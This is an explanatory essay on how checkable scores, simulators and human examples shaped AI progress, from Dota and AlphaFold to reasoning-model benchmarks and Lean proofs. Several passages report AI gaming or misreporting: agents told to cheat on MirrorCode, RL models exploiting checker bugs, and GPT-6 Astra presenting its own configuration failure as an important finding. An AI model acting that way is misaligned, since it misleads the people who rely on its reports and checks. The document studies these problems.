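In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map that each team can only partly see. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. OpenAI team members who knew the game wrote a reward that counted winning as well as events such as collecting resources and characters dying. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) found in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that these extra signals were important for successful training. They served the same purpose as the partial credit in the Manufactoria puzzles.

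OpenAI Five had no human games to imitate. It trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, on roughly 2 million frames of play every two seconds, or tens of thousands of years of Dota. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned, and 99.0% without those games. A more serious limitation is that the system supported only 17 of the game's 117 characters and used hand-written rules to decide what to buy.

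Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods can solve any continuous zero-sum contest between two teams (one side's gain is the other's loss) if hundreds of thousands of copies can run at once. These requirements are close to the two conditions, with an added restriction on the relationship between the players.

StarCraft II, a strategy game about building and commanding armies, needed more human help. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give two reasons simple self-play fails there. First, useful strategies are hard to discover. If a player who is good with ground troops builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, this usually lowers the score and discourages the first steps toward a strategy that might eventually be better. Second, training can cycle through strategies when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats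 A.

DeepMind overcame the first problem in AlphaStar with recordings of human games. AlphaStar first learned to imitate them, and during RL it received a penalty for departing from the imitated style. Sometimes it also got a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. To prevent circling, DeepMind trained it for 44 days against a league of almost 900 saved players, including some whose only purpose was to find weaknesses in the main players.

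Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players, and league training raised it above 99.8%. DeepMind (2019) reported that an earlier version trained only by imitation beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. The human opponents in the final evaluation didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, so the ranking doesn't show how it would do against people who could study it and play it repeatedly.

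In both video games, a reward for winning alone was too sparse to guide an untrained agent, so OpenAI added hints to the reward and DeepMind provided them mainly through examples.

### When the other players are people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres and usually need allies to win. Even in the version without messages, players have to cooperate through their moves. A program can score the game by counting supply centres and can simulate the rules, both as easily as in chess, so Diplomacy seems to satisfy both conditions.

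DORA, an agent trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that in the full seven-player game it "plays poorly with agents other than itself". In a two-player zero-sum game, an ideal strategy can't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. With seven players, the best move depends on what the others will recognise as an offer or a threat, and copies of one program can develop conventions that human players don't share.

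Successful agents therefore learned from people. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games before it practised against itself. The agent beat the popular rule-based programs. Later researchers added a penalty for departing too far from human play, which produced agents that predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did and played much better. Meta's Cicero, which played the version with messages in 2022, also learned from human games and conversations.

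Diplomacy shows that simulating the rules may not be enough when the real task involves people. Human games helped because the program could learn from them how people behave. Much of the work that AI might do in business or politics has the same difficulty, and few areas of either have 150,000 complete records to learn from.

### AlphaFold had a score and an archive

In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques could help with problems such as protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the task is to predict that shape from the sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely succeeded in 2020, but it did not learn by playing against itself as AlphaGo Zero had.

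The task had an unusually crisp measure. Since 1994, researchers in a contest called CASP have predicted structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. For the main score, assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one, calculate the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their correct positions, and average the four percentages. AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4 out of 100.

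Practice was much harder to simulate. A physical simulation of a protein usually advances in steps of about two femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second. Many proteins take milliseconds or longer to fold, and simulating one millisecond requires 500 billion steps, which is far too slow for millions of practice attempts.

AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had deposited in a public archive over almost 50 years. Each structure gave it the correct positions of thousands of atoms, which is much richer feedback than a win or a loss in a game. It also used large databases of related protein sequences, because two positions that tend to change together across species are often close together in the folded protein.

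In a sense, biologists had already made the attempts. Their results resemble Wei's answer keys, except that each answer could take a laboratory months or years. The training was closer to imitation than to RL, but the examples came from measurements of nature. Human skill therefore didn't limit the results in the same way that it limits a program that copies Go players, although errors in the measurements still did.

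Showing that a drug works is a different problem from predicting the structure of the protein it targets. An accurate structure can suggest where a molecule might attach, but it doesn't establish that the molecule will reach the right tissue, that blocking the protein will slow the disease, or that patients will tolerate the side effects. A computer can compare a prediction with a known structure in seconds, but answering those questions takes a trial, and no archive contains the result for a molecule that nobody has tested. AlphaFold's success is therefore good evidence that AI can advance where attempts are expensive and answers already exist, but much weaker evidence about tasks where every new answer needs a new experiment.

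### Why robots walk better than they fold laundry

Tesauro warned in 1995 that robot control might lose the great advantage of games, where a computer can simulate the whole environment. A real robot can practice only in real time, and somebody has to repair it when it falls. Tesauro suggested starting with problems that a computer could mostly simulate, such as planning a robot's path.

Walking is fairly easy to simulate because a robot's body consists mainly of rigid parts and its feet touch the ground at a few points. The reward is also simple, since the robot gains points for moving at the requested speed and loses them for falling or wasting energy. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor. The robots learned to walk on flat ground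 in under four minutes and on uneven ground in twenty, and the skill carried over to a real robot.

It carried over because the researchers trained it with *domain randomisation*, which changes properties such as friction, weight and motor strength between attempts. No simulator gets these properties exactly right, and a controller can come to depend on the errors. A robot that has practised on slippery and rough floors, with strong and weak motors, is more likely to cope with a real floor and motor. The range has to be wide enough to include the real values, but a very wide range makes the task harder to learn. The method also can't prepare a robot for an effect that the simulator leaves out. Berner and colleagues varied the conditions of Dota games for a similar reason, to prepare OpenAI Five for the strategies of human opponents.

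Handling objects depends much more on contact. The force on a fingertip changes with tiny differences in angle and pressure, and a small error can determine whether an object slips. Cloth is even harder, because a shirt can crumple into an enormous number of shapes.

In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube, using domain randomisation and about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A conventional program worked out the solution, and the hand only carried out the turns. It succeeded 60% of the time on moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the time on the hardest ones. OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in the same year with a broadly similar amount of practice. Both tasks had crisp rewards, but OpenAI Five trained in the real game, while the hand trained in an approximation of the physical world. Worn and broken parts also hurt the hand's performance, so simulation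 explains only some of the difference in results.

By 2025, walking robots could cover long distances, though not always reliably. Of the 21 humanoid robots that started a half marathon in Beijing that April, six finished, and the winner took about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The robots had problems with batteries and overheating as well as balance.

Robots that handled soft and varied objects were also improving, but with more human help. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a robot model that could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. It learned from human demonstrations, from its own attempts on real robots, and from people who took over to correct its mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, the practice and corrections more than doubled how many it completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate.

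This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of simulation, because handling objects is often also harder to score. A sensor can measure walking speed, but deciding whether a shirt is neatly folded takes a judge. The Rubik's Cube is easy to score, since a computer can check whether each turn succeeded, but the robot hand still had difficulty with it.

### Which condition mattered where

AlphaFold is the best evidence that a clear score matters, because it succeeded without a simulator that took little compute to run. The robot hand is the best evidence that accurate simulation matters, because a perfectly clear score and thousands of years of practice couldn't make up for the difference between simulated and real contact. Learning Go without human examples required both a clear score and a simulator that matched the real game. Dota and StarCraft had both too, but still needed hints or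 examples to get training started.

Where one of the conditions was missing or too weak, people usually supplied examples instead. Biologists had an archive of protein structures, Diplomacy players had left records of their games, and robot operators gave demonstrations. Large collections of human work also drove progress in translation and image generation, where quality is harder to score. A forecast based only on rewards and simulators would have missed several of these advances, so it also needs to account for the useful examples that already exist and the cost of making more.

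## What changed when language models were trained on checkable tasks?

Language models got most of their early ability from the text of books and the internet, the largest collection of human work available. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers trained these models much more heavily with RL than earlier ones, largely on problems whose answers a program could check. The approach soon spread across the industry.

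This is a rough natural experiment. If crisp rewards and attempts that take few resources matter as much as they seem to have in games, progress should have sped up from late 2024, and more in mathematics and programming than elsewhere. There is good evidence that progress sped up, but much less evidence about how this compares with progress in other kinds of work.

### Did progress speed up?

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tests whether the pace of progress changed on four measures.

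| Measure | What it is based on | Forecasts start from data up to | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Results on many benchmarks | June 2024 | Strong |
| METR time horizon | Length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes half the time | January 2024 | Strong |
| Mathematics index | Several sets of competition and research-level problems | September 2024 | Strong |
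| WeirdML index | Unusual machine-learning problems that a model solves by writing code | January 2025 | None |

Averaging raw scores would not work for the mathematics index, because some of its problems are far harder than others and not every model has attempted all of them. Epoch AI used a formula from the design of school and university exams:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This formula has the same form as the one for reward models, with the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty *b* replacing the scores of two answers. The extra number *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI then rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on the ECI.

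The report fits eight curves to each measure. The slowest is a straight line, meaning constant progress. The next is a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, followed by a line that may bend once. The other five keep getting steeper: a line with a slowly growing slope, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

A flexible curve can nearly always match past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error on later results. It then moved the cutoff forward by one result, refitted the curves, and repeated this until it reached the end of the data. The main test was the average error over the six months after each cutoff.

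Across the three measures that accelerated, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But when Epoch AI tested the ranking by leaving out some of the data, several of the steepening curves did about as well on individual measures. There is therefore strong evidence against a single straight line, but weaker evidence about what replaced it. Epoch AI also chose its curves in 2026, already knowing that reasoning models had arrived, which gave the pair of lines some advantage.

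Later results suggest that progress sped up once and then held steady, at least on the ECI. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would take 17 months at the faster rate and 40 at the slower one. The best score rose from about 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it reached 166 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The increase was roughly 15 points a year in both periods.

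Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suggested that the acceleration might be temporary, because the companies were scaling up expensive methods from a very low base. Two years of steady gains are some evidence against this, but progress could still slow once spending stops growing so quickly.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speedup in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, which is a slight problem for the thesis. One possible reason for the early date is that the fitted trend line can change slope but can't jump, so a sudden rise in scores would make it bend too early. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, a jump of only about 3.3 points in September would move the bend back to April. The same analysis dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024, which fits the arrival of reasoning models much better.

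### WeirdML and the missing comparison

WeirdML is the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of faster progress for reasoning models. A program measures the accuracy of whatever the model's code produces, so difficulty in checking the tasks doesn't explain this result.

Epoch AI suggests the reason is that WeirdML gives a model only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, while recent RL training has concentrated on settings where a model can usually run its code, read the error and try again. If this is right, a crisp score speeds up progress mainly when developers train on similar tasks. The explanation is plausible but untested. The test could also easily have missed a real change, because there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

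A larger problem is that the experiment has no control group. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, which the companies deliberately targeted and which are easy to mark automatically. The study has no measure of how quickly models improved at advice, management or literary writing. The results therefore support the claim that progress on checkable tasks sped up when training on them began, but not that it sped up more than progress on other tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither of the two models leading the ECI met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee when tested on Epoch AI's own work, but a single test can't show how fast models are improving.

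### Longer thinking arrived at the same time

Even the speed-up on checkable tasks may not come entirely from training. Reasoning models also use far more computing power for each answer, which may raise their scores by itself. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on its extended thinking multiplied this by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer.

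The effects of RL and extra thinking time are hard to separate, because RL is a large part of what made the extra time useful. Older models could also write at length, but they were worse at noticing a mistake and changing course. Comparing an old model and a new one with the same number of tokens therefore wouldn't cleanly separate the two effects. Epoch AI makes the related point that the share of the gain due to training depends on how much thinking the comparison allows.

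The distinction may matter less for forecasting than it seems. A checker can make additional compute useful both during training, by scoring attempts, and after training, by identifying which of the model's attempts worked.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, shows what models can do when checking is close to ideal. METR funded it and developed it with Epoch AI, and *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced the first results in April. An AI agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent can read the documentation and some example tests, and can run the original program on any input to see the output. The 25 programs include tools for compression, cryptography and bioinformatics.

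To pass a test, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including error messages. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests, because an agent that saw them all could store the answers in a table without writing a working program. The agent can run the visible tests at any time. Scoring takes place on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program, so the agent can't pass by calling it. The developers tested these defences by telling agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current version.

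In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which reports the result, estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is 80 to 680 hours, which would cost $4,000 to $34,000 even at $50 an hour. The estimate for the engineer is very wide, but even its low end is far more time and money than the AI needed.

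The gotree run technically failed because MirrorCode counts a task as solved only if every test passes, and the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001. The remaining test covered an unusual use of a command for editing dates. An engineer who delivered this would probably still get paid, so a pass-or-fail score can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

The original programs are open source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation may still have helped, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern. Some tasks also require the new program to be written in Ada, a less common language, so copying memorised code would not be enough.

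The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with 56% when the full benchmark came out in June 2026, that models from a year earlier scored about 30%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The 19-day run cost $2,600. Epoch AI's newer leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt, so its scores aren't comparable with these. Epoch AI still describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

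MirrorCode is probably a good guide to how well AI will move old systems to new languages, because the old system is a perfect working copy of what the customer wants. Very few software projects come with such a copy. MirrorCode is a poorer guide to projects where the hard part is finding out what the program should do. Matching output also doesn't show whether maintainers would accept the code.

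### Mathematics without an answer key

Mathematics has several kinds of automatic check, and they differ in how much somebody must already know.

*AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced a system that needs only a way to score candidates. A language model writes a program that builds a mathematical object, an evaluator scores the object, and the best programs go back to the model as starting points for the next round. The model doesn't learn from the scores, but they guide an evolutionary search, so a crisp reward is useful even without RL. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried the system on 67 problems. The system matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several.

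This kind of search can show that something exists, but not that nothing better does. For example, AlphaEvolve has improved some of the known lower bounds on Ramsey numbers. One Ramsey number is the smallest number of guests that guarantees a party will include either five people who all know each other or five who are all strangers. To show that 42 guests are too few, you only need to find one party of 42 with neither group, and a program can check that party quickly. Showing that some larger number is always enough takes an argument about every possible party. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians who worked on the 67 problems, says in a statement published by Google DeepMind (2026) that AlphaEvolve helps with such arguments indirectly, by quickly testing whether a conjectured inequality has counterexamples.

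FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems, uses an answer key. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026, while Fable 5 reached 88% on a revised version of it. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98%. The rise was huge, though the revision makes its exact size uncertain. With scores this high, the benchmark can no longer measure much progress, and writing a harder one takes people who can solve harder problems.

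Lean removes that limit because it checks the argument itself, without needing a reference answer. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Lean can therefore score an attempt at a problem that nobody has solved. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Mathlib as the main reason for using Lean, since Mathlib already holds a large body of verified mathematics.

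### How people checked the Riemann proof

The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the most demanding test yet of how far people can rely on a proof checker such as Lean. Xena points out that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could make it accept a false proof, and may well have others. RL can teach a model to exploit a repeatable mistake like that, and no person could have searched the proof's 17 million lines for signs of it.

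Xena had published four questions to ask about AI-written Lean proofs only nine days earlier, and the Lean and Mathlib communities worked through them:

1. Is the statement right? Alpöge had no chance to word it conveniently, Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, notes, because it was already in Mathlib.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people built all 175,187 files and got the same result.
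3. Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, so a bug would have had to fool all of them.

Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Lean files can run other code while they compile, and hostile code might have interfered with the result, so the communities also ran the checks on an exported copy that contained only the proof. Sutherland confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

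All this took about a day. Expert referees can take years to review a difficult proof of ordinary length, so the checker may have saved more human time than the AI did. The result alone doesn't show how much training against checkers contributed, compared with imitation, search or Alpöge's guidance.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, but not every published result goes through one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, and its models had spent an average of about three hours on each result. Around 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean catches.

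Some of the Lean code proves less than the paper it accompanies. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. theHigherGeometer (2026), who quotes this example from Xena, believes the code for another of the papers has the same problem.

A valid proof may also fail to improve anyone's understanding. Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, Cornelißen wrote that nobody had yet understood it. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and would not claim to *know* them without having studied the arguments. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cares most about the reliability of mathematics.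 A mathematician with that priority would get most of what matters from a checked proof that nobody understands, but Friedman would still need to understand it, and no program can score that work.

Lean also doesn't measure whether a statement is worth proving. It accepts a statement about the sum of two random 40-digit numbers as readily as the Riemann hypothesis, and there are infinitely many true statements that nobody will ever care about. The Riemann hypothesis was a good target because mathematicians had spent more than 150 years working out what would follow from it. They had also identified many other famous problems worth solving, so AI systems didn't have to.

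Developers could also score importance, for instance by counting how many later proofs use a theorem. That count would be easy to compute, but it might take years to become informative, and a model could quickly inflate it by proving thousands of useless theorems that rely on one another.

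## Is the pattern produced by what is easy to measure?

The evidence that progress sped up after 2024 comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The pattern may therefore reflect what researchers measure rather than where AI improves fastest. Researchers want to run a benchmark on every new model, so they usually build it from tasks that are easy to score. If AI were improving just as fast at management or teaching, hardly anyone would be recording it, and the published charts would look much the same.

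If the objection is right and only the measurement is uneven, people who grade hard-to-check work by hand should find that models do it about as well as they do checkable work.

The choice of tasks can mislead as well. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR says that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. Tasks that look hopeless therefore rarely get a benchmark, and the record probably contains too few cases of stagnation. METR adds that anything with an automatic grader can become a training environment. This is a problem for the data, but it also supports the thesis, because a grader used for training helps to cause the progress it measures.

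### Time horizons outside software

METR's original measurements of time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, covered software and research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended them by reusing nine existing benchmarks. It models the chance of success on a task with a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer. On METR's own tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. For multiple-choice questions, METR also corrects for lucky guesses.

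METR estimated both *h* and β for benchmarks with published results for individual tasks or difficulty levels. When only an overall score was available, METR assumed that β was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. This estimate can be badly wrong when the horizon is far from the typical length of the benchmark's tasks.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests, science questions and code | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
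| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 0.6 doublings a year |

The first two rows differ greatly in level but little in growth rate. A model that could handle 100 minutes of programming could handle only one to two and a half minutes of work on a screen. When two horizons double equally often, their ratio stays the same, and the weaker skill follows the same path later. METR put the delay in this case at about two years.

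Self-driving is falling further behind. A horizon that doubles 0.6 times a year grows about 3.5-fold in three years, while one that doubles every four months grows 512-fold.

None of this is direct evidence about hard-to-check work, because all of these domains have fairly clear scores. A program can inspect a computer after an agent has used it, so the difficulty of checking doesn't explain the short horizons in computer use. METR suggests poor tools as one cause, since OSWorld's creators traced 75% of failures on that computer-use benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks. Self-driving fits the thesis better. Its reward is crisp, since anyone can count how often a driver has to take over, but practice on real roads is slow and dangerous. However, this evidence covers only one company's system, and METR had to use a separate method for it.

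METR acknowledges that the benchmarks leave out most of the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It also thinks it plausible that people build benchmarks for domains where progress is about to happen, which would make growth look faster and more uniform than it is.

### Computer use after 2025

In 2025 METR could not say whether computer use would catch up or stagnate. Computer use has since improved a great deal. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where it spent about 40 minutes on each computer task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model had reached 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1 by November.

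These are percentages on changing versions of a benchmark, with partial credit, so we can't tell from them whether the horizon is still 40 to 100 times shorter. Software horizons have also become hard to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has included a warning since May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Still, the later results are much more consistent with a skill that started far behind and improved quickly than with one that was stuck.

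Physical work was further behind. METR's note puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### The same code with two graders

Comparing domains doesn't separate the effect of checkability from the effects of their other differences. METR's study of software maintainers avoids this problem by keeping the code the same and changing only the grader. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

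METR treats 68% as full marks because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes that their projects had once merged. A model whose fixes they accept 34% of the time therefore scores 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points below the automatic grader's, with a standard error of 2.7, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence about the rate of improvement is much weaker. METR's main estimate is that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5. The usual 95% range therefore runs from about −1 to +20, and the estimate moves around depending on how METR does the analysis:

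| Analysis | How much slower the maintainers' scores rose (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| No adjustment for the 68% baseline | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that were the best when released | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Only the Sphinx project | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| Only the scikit-learn project | −12.1 | 10.0 |

In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones. With five models and three projects, the study is too small to show whether the gap is growing.

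The reasons for rejection show that the quality of the code improved between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the number of fixes that passed the tests rose only from 60 to 63. Here the objection is right, on a small scale, because the models got better at something that the benchmark didn't score.

The gap isn't a fixed limit on ability, and METR expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. The study doesn't show what causes the gap, and at least two explanations are plausible. Training against tests may not improve qualities the tests leave out, or clean and idiomatic code may be harder to produce.

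METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, had a starker result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real programming tasks without seeing the tests, and passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its attempts and judged that none was ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked adequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a passing attempt, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers averaged for a whole task.

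The two studies differ too much to show a jump from no acceptable code to a good deal of it. Reviewers in the later study had instructions to ignore missing tests, and its human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier one. In 2025, METR did see the model make partial progress on documentation and code quality, and suggested that these softer goals might be improving at a similar pace from a lower level.

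### When experts compare the work

Software is a mild case, because tests capture much of what maintainers want. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025, covers work that has no such tests. Its tasks come from occupations such as editing, real estate and social work, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that, on 220 tasks, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as a professional's or better 47.6% of the time.

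TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives GDPval scores of 12.4% for GPT-4o, 34.1% for o3 and 38.8% for GPT-5. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so OpenAI's models gained about 26 points in 15 months. The best score has since reached roughly 74%. GDPval is the strongest evidence for the objection because models improved quickly, to about the level of professionals, on work that no simple program can grade.

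The GDPval tasks are a favorable selection, though. Greg Burnham, Epoch AI's head of benchmarking, says in a 2026 Epoch AI podcast that the model receives the documents it needs and usually returns a document. An expert can judge the result in one sitting. This makes checking expensive, but not slow, dangerous or especially contentious, and cost is the easiest of these obstacles to remove with money.

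### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can produce finished commercial work. It contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. A project might be an animated advertisement for a tree-care company or a new version of an engagement ring with a different stone. People compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that meet this standard.

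*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a best automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised it to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic listed 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than 16 times the best rate 13 months earlier. It listed 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the rise to 15.8% came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Even so, the score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% within a year, so the earlier score was a very poor basis for concluding that this kind of work was out of reach.

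GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, which most mathematicians couldn't solve, but completed only about a fifth of a set of projects that ordinary freelancers had completed. One possible reason is that the projects are harder to check. Another is that many of them require design software, and the Center for AI Safety considers operating such software one of the weakest skills of current agents.

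### What happens when a model does the grading

An AI judge is one way around the shortage of human graders. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened both versions of a project in the appropriate software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, then tried it on newer ones.

| Models | Human graders | AI judge |
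|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The people found that the success rate had roughly doubled, while the judge's verdicts implied about a sixfold improvement. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them. But anyone who used it to measure progress would have greatly overestimated the pace.

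One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to notice the difference between it and the picture, and an AI judge that is poor at using design software will be poor at this too.

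This reverses the usual worry. Hard-to-check progress can go unrecorded, but when researchers automate the checking, they can also record progress that hasn't happened.

### Selection in both directions

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems that improve on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to become more useful in practice, but they warn that the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do whole jobs. Because people grade the work, the tasks don't need an automatic verifier, but they still have to be self-contained enough to supply as a set of files.

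Some benchmark developers choose tasks for their relevance to AI. *GDPx*, a benchmark from November 2026, has 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they left out industries like government and real estate because they want to track the fields where the best models will matter most. This is a sensible way to compare expensive models, but treating the tasks as a sample of the economy would make progress look more widespread than it is.

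Task selection can also hide progress. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff. They removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. On the remaining tasks, the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average. Including the chart-making task would have raised that average.

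Measured progress also depends on the pass mark. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work in that test, so the score would have been 0% instead of 65% if only work acceptable without revision had counted. Under that stricter rule, a model could improve for years while scoring 0%, then appear to improve suddenly. This may partly explain why early scores on the Remote Labor Index were flat.

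Hong and colleagues also found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. In one small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. No automatic error message would have revealed the mistake, and a reader who knew less about the subject might have believed the finding.

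### How much of the pattern survives

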